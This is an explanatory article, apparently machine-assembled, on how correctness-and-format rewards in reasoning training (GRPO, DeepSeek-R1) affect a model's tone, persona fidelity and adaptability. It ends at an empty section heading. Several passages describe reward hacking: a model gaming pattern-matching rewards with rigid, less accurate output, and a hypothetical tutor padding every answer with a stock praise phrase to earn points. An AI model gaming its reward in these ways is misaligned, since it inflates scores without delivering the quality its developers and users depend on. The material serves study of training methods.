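# Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers and format, and what happens to tone, persona and adaptability

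## How reasoning training scores an answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using scores from a computer program that checks each answer. It suits problems with a checkable result, mostly in mathematics, programming and science. Developers use it heavily to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they reply. According to Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use it successfully, and the rest of the industry soon took it up. The score covers whether the final answer is right and, often, whether the output has a required layout. Training can run for thousands of steps on this score, which doesn't measure other things users care about, such as how the model addresses them, whether it stays in the role its instructions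 set, and whether it adjusts to the person asking.

### Policies, samples and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Sampling means drawing a response at random from that distribution, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the same prompt gives different responses on different tries. The reward is a single number for a finished response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the same book, reduces the update to the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. The update makes the response more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative. For this number, most current algorithms use the advantage, which is how far the reward is above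 or below some baseline.

Before RLVR, the reward usually came from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers fit a reward model to their judgements, and the policy trains against that model's scores. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where scoring the reply means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no reference answer to compare it with. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the verifier uses a short search pattern to extract the number from the box at the end of the response, then compares it with 77. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If the prompt asks for a Fibonacci function, the verifier runs the code on a few inputs with known outputs. Some set-ups give partial credit for passing some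 of the tests.

Most versions of the method started out with one more term, the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy from before the training began, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the KL divergence measures how far the two distributions have drifted apart and β sets the price. This is the one term in the objective that bears on tone or character at all, and it does so only by resisting change of every kind. It has been getting weaker. In Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture from a course on the textbook, the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3 appear as examples with no KL penalty, and the Kimi recipes have no reference model either.

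### The reward behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The standard example of a rule-based reward comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained it directly from a base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward was a plain sum with equal weights:

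reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The supplement to the preprint version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the accuracy checks by subject. For mathematics, a program matches the final number, expression or equation against a reference answer and awards 1 or 0. Competition code has to pass hidden tests. Science questions are multiple choice, so the program only compares the chosen option with the key. The developers left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness was hard to determine.

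Rule-based checks can be too strict even for plain answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes a project that filtered mathematical reasoning traces for correct answers. The project kept 25% of the traces under a rule-based check and 73% when a language model judged the answers. The rules had presumably rejected many correct answers written in unexpected notation.

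DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between designated tags, so that a program or reader could tell the reasoning from the answer. The reward has no bearing on style. In the review *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*, Jin, Tangsrivimol and colleagues (2025) point out that purely rule-based rewards struggle with stylistic appropriateness and conversational cues, but they credit the format reward with making output more readable. That is generous, because Guo and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response, even though it had trained with the format reward throughout.

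Other developers use similar rewards, with small variations. Of the fifteen replication models that Zhang and colleagues tabulate, eight trained on accuracy and format, five on accuracy alone, and two on accuracy and length. The rewards are not always weighted equally. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct format, and awards the point for correctness only if the format is right. Yes-or-no checks were still in use in November 2026, when *AffToM* (2026) applied them to questions about what people in a group feel and what they believe about one another's feelings. It adds other rewards, including one for naming the right character's perspective, but its correctness reward only checks whether the model's answer letter matches the correct one.

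DeepSeek chose not to train a neural reward model for reasoning, and Guo and colleagues give two reasons. In their experience, such models are open to reward hacking during large-scale training, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model to score well without the quality the score should measure. Retraining the reward model to fix those flaws would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the whole process. This argument is about reasoning tasks, where a rule can score the answer. They concede that a dependable reward is hard to build for a task such as writing, and DeepSeek did use reward models for general prompts in a later stage of training DeepSeek-R1.

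### Group relative policy optimization

The algorithm that turned these rewards into updates was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, which predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. That prediction is hard to make when a model may revise or contradict its own earlier steps, as *DeepSeek-R1* notes. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes for each one

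A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is the response's own reward. A response therefore gains or loses only by comparison with its siblings, and the single value A applies to every token in it. The algorithm also limits how much any one update can change the probability of a response, by clipping the ratio between its new and old probabilities.

For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question and processed 32 questions per step, over 10,400 steps. They set the penalty weight β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so by the end the penalty no longer kept the model close to the way it had written at the start.

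### Tone, persona and adaptability

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) expresses the verifier's score as V(z) = V(a(z)), where z is the model's reasoning and a(z) is the final answer it reaches. The score depends only on that answer, so any two responses with the same final answer get the same accuracy reward, however else they differ. Three of those differences matter here, and tutoring offers a good example of each.

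Tone is how a response addresses its reader, for instance warmly or briskly, formally or casually. *REAT* (2026), a framework for training mathematics tutors, treats part of tone as empathy. On its scoring rubric, a tutor earns the top mark by acknowledging the pupil's feelings specifically and in a way that helps the pupil carry on. For example, when a pupil writes "I'm hopeless at this", the tutor can respond to that feeling or go straight to explaining the common denominator.

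Persona fidelity is how closely a model keeps to the role it was given. Oh and colleagues use a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to tell the model to play a kindergartener, then give it competition-style mathematics problems. A correct solution in textbook prose would earn the full accuracy reward even though it would completely fail to portray a five-year-old.

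Adaptability is the capacity to change a response to suit the request and the person. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of AI mathematics tutors, describes two pupils with opposite needs. One is an anxious novice, whom the tutor should encourage and guide through the work in very small steps. The other is advanced, in a hurry and wants the key trick, so the tutor should leave out emotional support and filler. One of the benchmark's criteria is whether the response adapts its tone, level of detail and strategy to the pupil. This separates adaptability from tone, since a tutor that is warm to everybody would have the wrong tone for the advanced pupil. A grader cannot judge adaptability from a single response and has to compare responses to different people.

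### Four answers to an anxious pupil

Suppose a tutor bot is being trained with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward and told to play a ship's cook who explains everything through food. A pupil who is nervous about fractions asks for 3/4 + 1/6, and the policy samples four responses, all in the required format. Response A reassures the pupil, stays in character, cuts a pie into twelfths and reaches 11/12. Response B gives the conversion and the answer in one curt line. Response C explains the sum well but drops the cook persona and sounds like a generic assistant. Response D is as kind as A and also stays in character, but it wrongly adds the numerators and the denominators to get 4/10.

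| Response | Accuracy | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and warm | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 |
| B: correct and curt | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 |
| C: correct, out of persona | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 |
| D: warm but wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.73 |

The group mean is 1.75. Three answers deviate from it by 0.25 and one by −0.75, so the variance is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing each deviation by 0.433 gives the last column. The warm answer, the curt answer and the answer that dropped the persona all get the same reinforcement. Training makes every token of D less likely, including the kind words as well as the bad arithmetic.

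All four responses earned the format points, so subtracting the mean cancelled them out. Giving format a weight of 0.1 would change the rewards to 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1 but leave the advantages the same. If D had also been correct, all four rewards would have been equal and every advantage would have been zero, so the policy would have learned nothing from the group about fractions or kindness. According to Zhang and colleagues, several developers discard such groups as useless for training.

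Many versions of GRPO break the tie between A and B because they average the update over the tokens in each response. Zhang and colleagues describe work showing that this favours shorter responses among the correct ones. The curt answer would then be reinforced more strongly per token, even if nobody intended to train a curt tutor.

### Omitted, hacked and reversed

The tutor's reward omits warmth, so making a correct answer warmer without changing anything else doesn't affect its score. A reward can fail to encourage a quality in two other ways, which can be told apart by the same test of changing only that quality and checking how the score responds.

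A policy hacks a reward when it raises its score without improving the quality the reward was meant to measure. *CLARity* (2025) reports an attempt to reward consistent reasoning by matching fixed text patterns. The model learned to write shorter, rigid responses that fitted the patterns, and its answer accuracy on the validation set fell by 11.4%. A rule that rewarded warmth could be hacked in the same way. *MMTutorBench* suggests "You're doing great" as a phrase for the anxious pupil. If a program gave a point for that string, the policy could earn the point by adding the phrase to every response, including D's wrong answer.

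With a reversed reward, improving the quality lowers the score. The measurement can be accurate, but what it measures competes with the quality. Length rewards are the plainest example. Zhang and colleagues list several that favour brevity, including one that gives a correct answer a higher score the more concise it is. Under such a rule, B scores higher than A. Whether that is a fault depends on the pupil, since the advanced one in a hurry would also prefer B.

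Format rules can have the same effect by accident. The format rule in *AffToM* allows no text outside the reasoning and answer blocks, and only a single letter inside the answer block. If the tutor bot had a similarly strict rule and A's encouragement came after the answer block, A would lose its format point. The rewards would then be 1, 2, 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages would be −1, +1, +1 and −1. The update would discourage A, the correct and kind answer, as strongly as the wrong one.

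## Why an unrewarded quality can change during training

In the tutoring example, the warm answer and the curt answer earned the same advantage because both were correct. Over many questions, however, one style may be correct more often than the other. If a model makes more mistakes when it writes warmly, training will discourage warm responses more often than curt ones, and warmth will decline even though the verifier never measures it. Oh and colleagues worked out how large this effect would be under ideal conditions.

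### The best policy under a correctness reward

The calculation starts from the usual objective with its KL penalty, written out for a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and R(y) the reward. The best policy maximises

Σ π(y)·R(y) − β Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution step by step. A Lagrange multiplier λ handles the constraint, and setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

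R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and folding everything that is the same for all responses into one constant, leaves

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·e^(R(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β), leaves the wrong ones alone, and rescales the total to 1. Any two correct responses keep the ratio they started with. If the reference model was twice as likely to give correct answer A as correct answer B, so is the optimal policy, whatever their tone.

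### The style filter

Oh and colleagues split each response into a style s, which covers tone, vocabulary, formatting and adherence to a persona, and the reasoning z that leads to the answer. They assume that the model picks a style and then reasons within it, and that the verifier checks the answer but not the style. They also assume that a persona instruction affects only which style the model picks, so two personas that lead to the same style have the same chance of a correct answer. They call the split a simplification, since real models mix style and reasoning. The derivation also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

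Let μ(s,x) be the chance that the reference model solves problem x when it writes in style s. Within that style, the optimal policy multiplies a fraction μ of the probability by e^(1/β) and the remaining 1 − μ by 1. These add up to

μ·e^(1/β) + (1 − μ) = 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)·μ

so the new weight of the style is

π*(s) ∝ π_ref(s)·[1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)·μ(s,x)]

Suppose a tutor writes warmly 60% of the time and tersely 40% of the time, and is right in 50% of its warm answers and 80% of its terse ones. At β = 0.5, e^(1/β) is about 7.39. The warm style's weight is 0.6 × (1 + 6.39 × 0.5) = 2.52 and the terse style's is 0.4 × (1 + 6.39 × 0.8) = 2.44, so the share of warm answers falls from 60% to 2.52/4.96, or about 51%. The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies of the warm style, keeping the terse style at 80%.

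| Accuracy of warm answers | Warm share before | At β = 0.5 | As β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

In the last column, as β approaches 0, the optimal policy becomes the reference model with its wrong answers removed, so the warm share becomes the share of warm answers among the correct ones. In the middle row that is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.32). For most training runs, the optimal policy is very close to this limit, since even β = 0.05 makes e^(1/β) about 485 million.

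The ideal optimum therefore shifts style only as far as styles differ in correctness, and those differences can be small. When Oh and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B competition-style maths problems, it solved 70.8% when told to be a kindergartener and 72.6% when told to be a PhD graduate. If two equally common styles had those accuracies, the filter would reduce the childlike style's share from 50% to 49.4%. This is only a rough guide, because a model told to be a kindergartener may not write like one.

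The style that training favours can also vary from problem to problem. In controlled experiments with small models that could reason in more than one direction, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught the models to use the reasoning pattern best suited to each type of problem. When the researchers changed the mix of problems, the share of forward-style reasoning changed accordingly. A training set full of problems that suit terse working would shift a model's overall style in the same way.

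### Where real training departs from the optimum

The filter assumes that the policy can remove its wrong answers one by one within each style. A model often can't tell its wrong warm answers from its right ones. At the opposite extreme, the accuracy of each style never improves and the policy can only choose between styles. The average reward for a style is then μ, and the general formula becomes

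π*(s) ∝ π_ref(s)·e^(μ(s)/β)

With the tutor's accuracies of 50% and 80%, the warm share falls to 45% at β = 0.5, not much lower than before, and to 0.4% at β = 0.05. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a similar collapse occurs even when the KL penalty is computed in the other direction, KL(reference ‖ policy), which heavily penalizes abandoning anything the reference model does. Under its bound, the tutor's accuracy gap of 0.3 would give the terse style a share of at least 90% at β = 0.05. Real training probably falls between the two extremes, since models also get better at solving problems within a style.

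Even two equally accurate styles may not keep their shares. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome to the practice of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty merely counteracts. A simple case illustrates this. Give every response its own adjustable score, with higher scores meaning higher probability. Plain gradient ascent raises each score at a rate of

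probability × (reward − mean reward)

Suppose the policy gives a correct warm answer with probability 0.5, a correct terse answer with probability 0.3 and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. The mean reward is 0.8, so the warm answer's score rises at a rate of 0.10 and the terse answer's at 0.06. The warm answer's score rises faster because the model samples that style more often, so training reinforces it more often. The gap keeps growing until the wrong answers are gone.

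Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, observed a collapse of this kind in the format of solutions, which their reward ignored. They pretrained small models from scratch on sets of maths solutions with recognisable layouts, some in code and some in prose, then trained them on grade-school maths problems with a reward for accuracy alone. At the start of this training, one model produced 62% of its solutions in the layout of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in that of another dataset, TinyGSM. Within one pass over the problems, it had converged on the TinyGSM layout. The ideal filter could raise a 28% share to 95% against a rival at 62% only if the winning format were more than 40 times as accurate.

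Zhao and colleagues report that in most runs the model converged on the most accurate format. But when they doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, which left the starting shares about the same, the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 layout even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start. The model's overall accuracy fell, and they call this a failure mode. Scale also affected the outcome, with 150-million-parameter models tending towards code and billion-parameter models towards prose.

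In the same experiments, raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose solutions in a model that wrote only code at the lower value, with about the same final accuracy. This is direct evidence that the KL penalty can protect an unrewarded style, at least on the prompts used in training. Another model, pretrained on TinyGSM alone, settled on one kind of quotation mark for the descriptions inside its code, a choice that can hardly have affected whether its answers were right.

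Sampling noise can also change an unrewarded quality such as tone. Suppose warm and terse answers are each right half the time, and the model samples one of each. Half the time exactly one of them is correct, and the update then favours its style by luck. These effects cancel out on average, but a finite run can still leave the model warmer or terser than it was at the start, and the correctness reward does not reverse the change.

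### From maths prompts to conversation

A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt can alter the response to another. Training the tutor on fractions can therefore change its other conversations. The formula doesn't capture this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied this effect between maths problems. Once every sampled answer to a problem is correct, GRPO gets no signal from it, but updates from other problems can still change how the model responds to it. They found that as training continued, the model began to fail some problems it had already solved, and average accuracy hid the loss. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports the same on the training problems themselves. In maths, the model kept improving on some problems, but growing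 losses on others offset much of the gain. A correctness reward can detect those losses when the problem comes up again, but it can't detect the same kind of drift if it makes the tutor colder in conversation.

The KL penalty helps little here because training computes it on the maths prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the drop in performance on an earlier task by how far the policy has moved on that task's own prompts. For a score between 0 and 1, the inequality behind the bound limits the drop to √(KL/2). To guarantee that a warmth score falls by no more than 0.1, the divergence over a whole conversational reply must stay below 0.02, or 0.0001 per token in a 200-token reply. A larger divergence might do no harm, since this is only an upper limit, but measuring the divergence on maths prompts alone provides no such guarantee.

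Persona instructions raise the same difficulty. Standard RLVR trains on problems without a persona, so it applies the filter to the styles the model uses by default. An instruction to be a ship's cook elicits styles that the model may rarely have sampled during training. Oh and colleagues therefore propose adding varied personas to the training prompts, so that the model learns the filter over a wider range of styles.

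### Paying for some tasks and not others

Economists have a more general theory of what happens to unrewarded work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

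In the model, this depends on whether effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder or easier. If more time on tested skills makes further effort on creative thinking harder, the tasks are substitutes, and a bonus for test scores draws effort away from creative thinking. If work on one makes the other easier, they are complements, and the bonus increases effort on both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme example is a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor can shift effort freely between the two, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then moves all the effort to punctuality, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. In the model, people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus, so the contractor still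 makes some effort at courtesy under a fixed wage. A tutor bot that is already warm before RLVR is in a similar position, except that its training has no equivalent of a fixed wage and rewards only measured work.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that a system divides limited effort between several qualities, with diminishing returns to each, and that evaluation covers only some of them. Each scored quality gets a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is its true value to the designer, r is its weight in the evaluation and λ is how far the evaluation drives behaviour. An unscored quality gets only (1 − λ)w. For example, suppose correctness and warmth are equally valuable (w = 1 for both), the evaluation rewards only correctness (r = 1), and λ = 0.5. Correctness then gets a weight of 1 and warmth gets 0.5.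 If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system spends 80% of its effort on correctness and 20% on warmth, while the designer would want half on each.

Wang and Huang prove that an unscored quality never gets more effort than the designer would ideally give it, and usually gets less. But they compare the result with that ideal, not with the system before training, so their theorem doesn't show that training makes an unrewarded quality worse. A tutor that was too cold before training and stayed equally cold would fit the theorem. They also note that an unscored quality can "free-ride" on a scored one if the same effort improves both. Training on correct reasoning might improve clear explanation in this way, but it is harder to see why it would improve sympathy.

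### When omitted qualities fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a stronger conclusion. It models the world as a set of attributes that people value, each with a minimum level, and a resource constraint limits how high they can go together. If a machine optimises an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

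To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in the final state. The machine could then lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an included attribute, and score higher, so that state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes' levels can add up to at most 100. If each attribute is at 5, the total value is 20. If the objective covers only two attributes and the lowest possible level is 0, those two rise to about 7.07 each and the others fall to 0, for a total of 14.1. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss of value has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute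 must be able to fall far enough.

These results apply only if the qualities draw on a shared resource, and it isn't obvious that tone and correctness do. Probability is limited, so making terse responses more likely makes warm ones less likely, but a single response can be both warm and correct. Tokens are limited too. Oh and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens in their training runs, but a sentence of reassurance would easily fit unless the solution nearly reached the cap. Network capacity might also be a shared resource, though it is hard to say how much of it a kind tone requires.

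The proof also requires an objective that keeps rising as the included attributes improve, but a verifier's score stops at 1. Once an answer is correct, making it colder can't raise the score, so the step that trades warmth for reward fails. Where correctness is the only reward and there is plenty of room to write, the theorem gives little reason to expect warmth to collapse. A reward for brevity changes this, because every kind word then lowers the score. Some personas also conflict directly with correctness, such as a kindergartener who has to solve competition problems without algebra.

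Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, because any gain in the objective is then a real gain. They concede that this is hard to do when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. The KL penalty is a crude way to attempt it without such a list.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets little

Several studies since 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, with a reward for success and no KL penalty, then tested it on older abilities such as general knowledge, common sense, instruction following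 and coding. As the reinforcement-learning models improved at a new task, their scores on the older abilities barely changed. SFT models that did similarly well on the new task lost much of their older abilities.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it trains on responses the model has just produced. Each update changes the probabilities of things the model was already fairly likely to write, whereas SFT can pull it towards text it would never have produced. To test this, they trained one model only on its own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, and it forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO. Training that used negative examples from another model caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT.

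Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the model can represent any distribution, that policy is the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which is the β → 0 limit of the style filter. So even with no penalty, style would shift only as far as correctness required. But the proof treats training as a series of exact projections, and the plain gradient steps in the warm and terse example follow a different path. The format collapse in *Echo Chamber* is also hard to reconcile with the result.

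Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They ran GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0), and forgetting was similar in both, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. The penalty therefore explained little of the advantage, which they too credit to on-policy data.

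Chen and colleagues also present a toy model in which reinforcement learning can cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A policy with a single peak has to leave the old behaviour to reach the new one. To overlap 90% with the new task, it lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old behaviour under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under SFT. With two separate peaks, reinforcement learning moved one and left the other nearly intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are more like the two-peak case. That is plausible for arithmetic and general knowledge, but a model's tone when it explains fractions and its tone when it comforts somebody may be less separate. If so, the single-peak case would fit better.

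Theoretical work suggests the same, with similar conditions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that updates of the kind used in reinforcement learning disturb an old behaviour only through its overlap with the new one, and that this overlap shrinks exponentially as the two become less similar. This result assumes that the training target explicitly includes the old behaviour. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning amplifies all of a model's valid strategies, while SFT reinforces only the ones in its examples. However, one of the paper's SFT models beat the reinforcement-learning models on a difficult science test outside the training material.

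Researchers disagree about whether KL divergence explains the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence measured on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points per comparison. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the reinforcement-learning model's outputs moved further from the original than the SFT model's did, yet it kept its old abilities better and its internal circuits for the old task changed less.

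That last result means that a model's writing can change a good deal while its abilities survive. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured forgetting mostly as lost accuracy on benchmarks, and a tutor that had turned cold could score as well as before on general knowledge, arithmetic and coding. Their findings make a broad loss of ability from RLVR unlikely, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Finding out whether warmth survives requires comparing a model's conversations from before and after training.

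## What correctness rewards do to conversational quality

Most before-and-after comparisons of reasoning training measure conversational quality with two automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. For each one, an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares responses) picks the better of the model's response and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the model's share of wins, with a statistical correction because judges tend to prefer longer responses. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 harder prompts and an early version of GPT-4 as the usual opponent. Both benchmarks measure overall preference, so a response can win because it is warmer, but also because it is more accurate, more complete or better organised.

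### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

Guo and colleagues ran both benchmarks at every stage of DeepSeek-R1's training. They had found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions because its training covered only reasoning tasks. They trained DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model, alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and saving a checkpoint after each of the four stages.

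The first stage, which produced the checkpoint Dev1, used thousands of examples to teach the model to reason in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, annotators took correct, readable solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Zero and rewrote the reasoning to sound more natural. A language model then rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, but the new examples used "I" because the developers thought users would find it more engaging.

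The developers produced Dev2 by training Dev1 with reinforcement learning on maths, code, science and logic problems. They used the rule-based reward from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, plus a term for keeping the reasoning in one language. Another round of SFT, on reasoning and general material such as writing, produced Dev3. The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. The developers waited until the final 400 steps to add general prompts, including creative writing and role-play, and to score the responses with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

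| Checkpoint | Latest training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Correctness and format only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT on conversational reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general material | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with preference rewards added | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

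The step from Dev1 to Dev2 comes closest to isolating the effect of correctness rewards. AIME rose by 15 points and AlpacaEval by 5.7, while Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning training had limited influence on user preference, and these results support that conclusion. If every Arena-Hard prompt were a simple win or loss, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a fall of 3.8 could easily be noise. The AlpacaEval gain is a little over two standard errors, so it is more likely to be real.

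In the last stage, AIME rose by only 1.7 points, while AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 and Arena-Hard by 16.7. The Arena-Hard figure probably overstates the improvement, because the helpfulness reward model was trained on judgements that another DeepSeek model made using Arena-Hard's prompt. The training target was therefore very close to the test. Under that prompt, which *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces, the judge writes its own answer, looks for mistakes in both responses, and weighs how helpful, relevant and concise they are, as well as how creative when the task calls for it. Warmth and tone are not among the criteria, so a model could gain many points on Arena-Hard without becoming any kinder. AlpacaEval uses a different prompt and its score rose even more, which suggests that the improvement went beyond Arena-Hard's criteria.

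DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored only 24.7 on AlpacaEval, but the stage-by-stage results include no score for the base model, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning raised or lowered the figure. The 25-point gap between R1-Zero and Dev1 isn't a before-and-after comparison either, because DeepSeek trained the two models separately from the same base.

The last stage introduced preference rewards and general prompts together, so either could have caused the gains. Perhaps training on conversational requests is enough, whatever the reward.

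### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They started mainly from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Each run made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts, with the same PPO settings and no KL penalty.

The prompts came from three pools: competition maths problems, questions from the web with known answers, and open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The web questions were mostly about science and engineering but also covered business, economics and history. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics.

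Either a verifier or a reward model supplied the reward for the maths and web questions. The verifier, a program for maths and a small language model for web questions, checked only the final answer. The reward model, which had 8 billion parameters, scored the whole response without seeing the reference answer. It also scored responses to the chat requests in every run. On maths, the verifier and reward-model runs used the same problems in the same order.

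| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

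The prompts and the reward made little difference on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, or on HumanEval, a programming test. The model trained on chat came within a point of the model trained on maths with a verifier, even though it never received a reward for matching a known answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good preference model may capture some aspects of correctness. They also checked the errors on MATH500 and found that the gains came from better reasoning rather than tidier answer formats. The maths-trained model kept a small lead on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% on three years of AIME papers against 11.7% for the chat-trained model.

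The same two models scored 29.9 and 61.2 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the maths problems accounted for only 4.4 points of the difference, and then moving from maths to chat prompts accounted for the other 26.9. On the web questions, replacing the verifier added 12.7 points. So training on competition maths does little to improve conversation, even when the reward covers conversational quality. The maths prompts ask for step-by-step working and a boxed answer, which leaves less room for responses to differ in how well they converse than an open-ended request does.

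The chat-trained model also wrote longer responses, with a median length of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval, compared with roughly 440 for the models trained with verifiers. To test whether length explained the gap, Yin and colleagues used Arena-Hard's style control, which statistically removes the effects of length and of formatting such as headings and lists. The chat-trained model's score fell from 79.4 to 77.0 and the verified maths model's from 64.2 to 62.8, so most of the gap remained. Style control does not adjust for tone, so the remaining gap could come from wording, content or both.

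### An improvement that levels off

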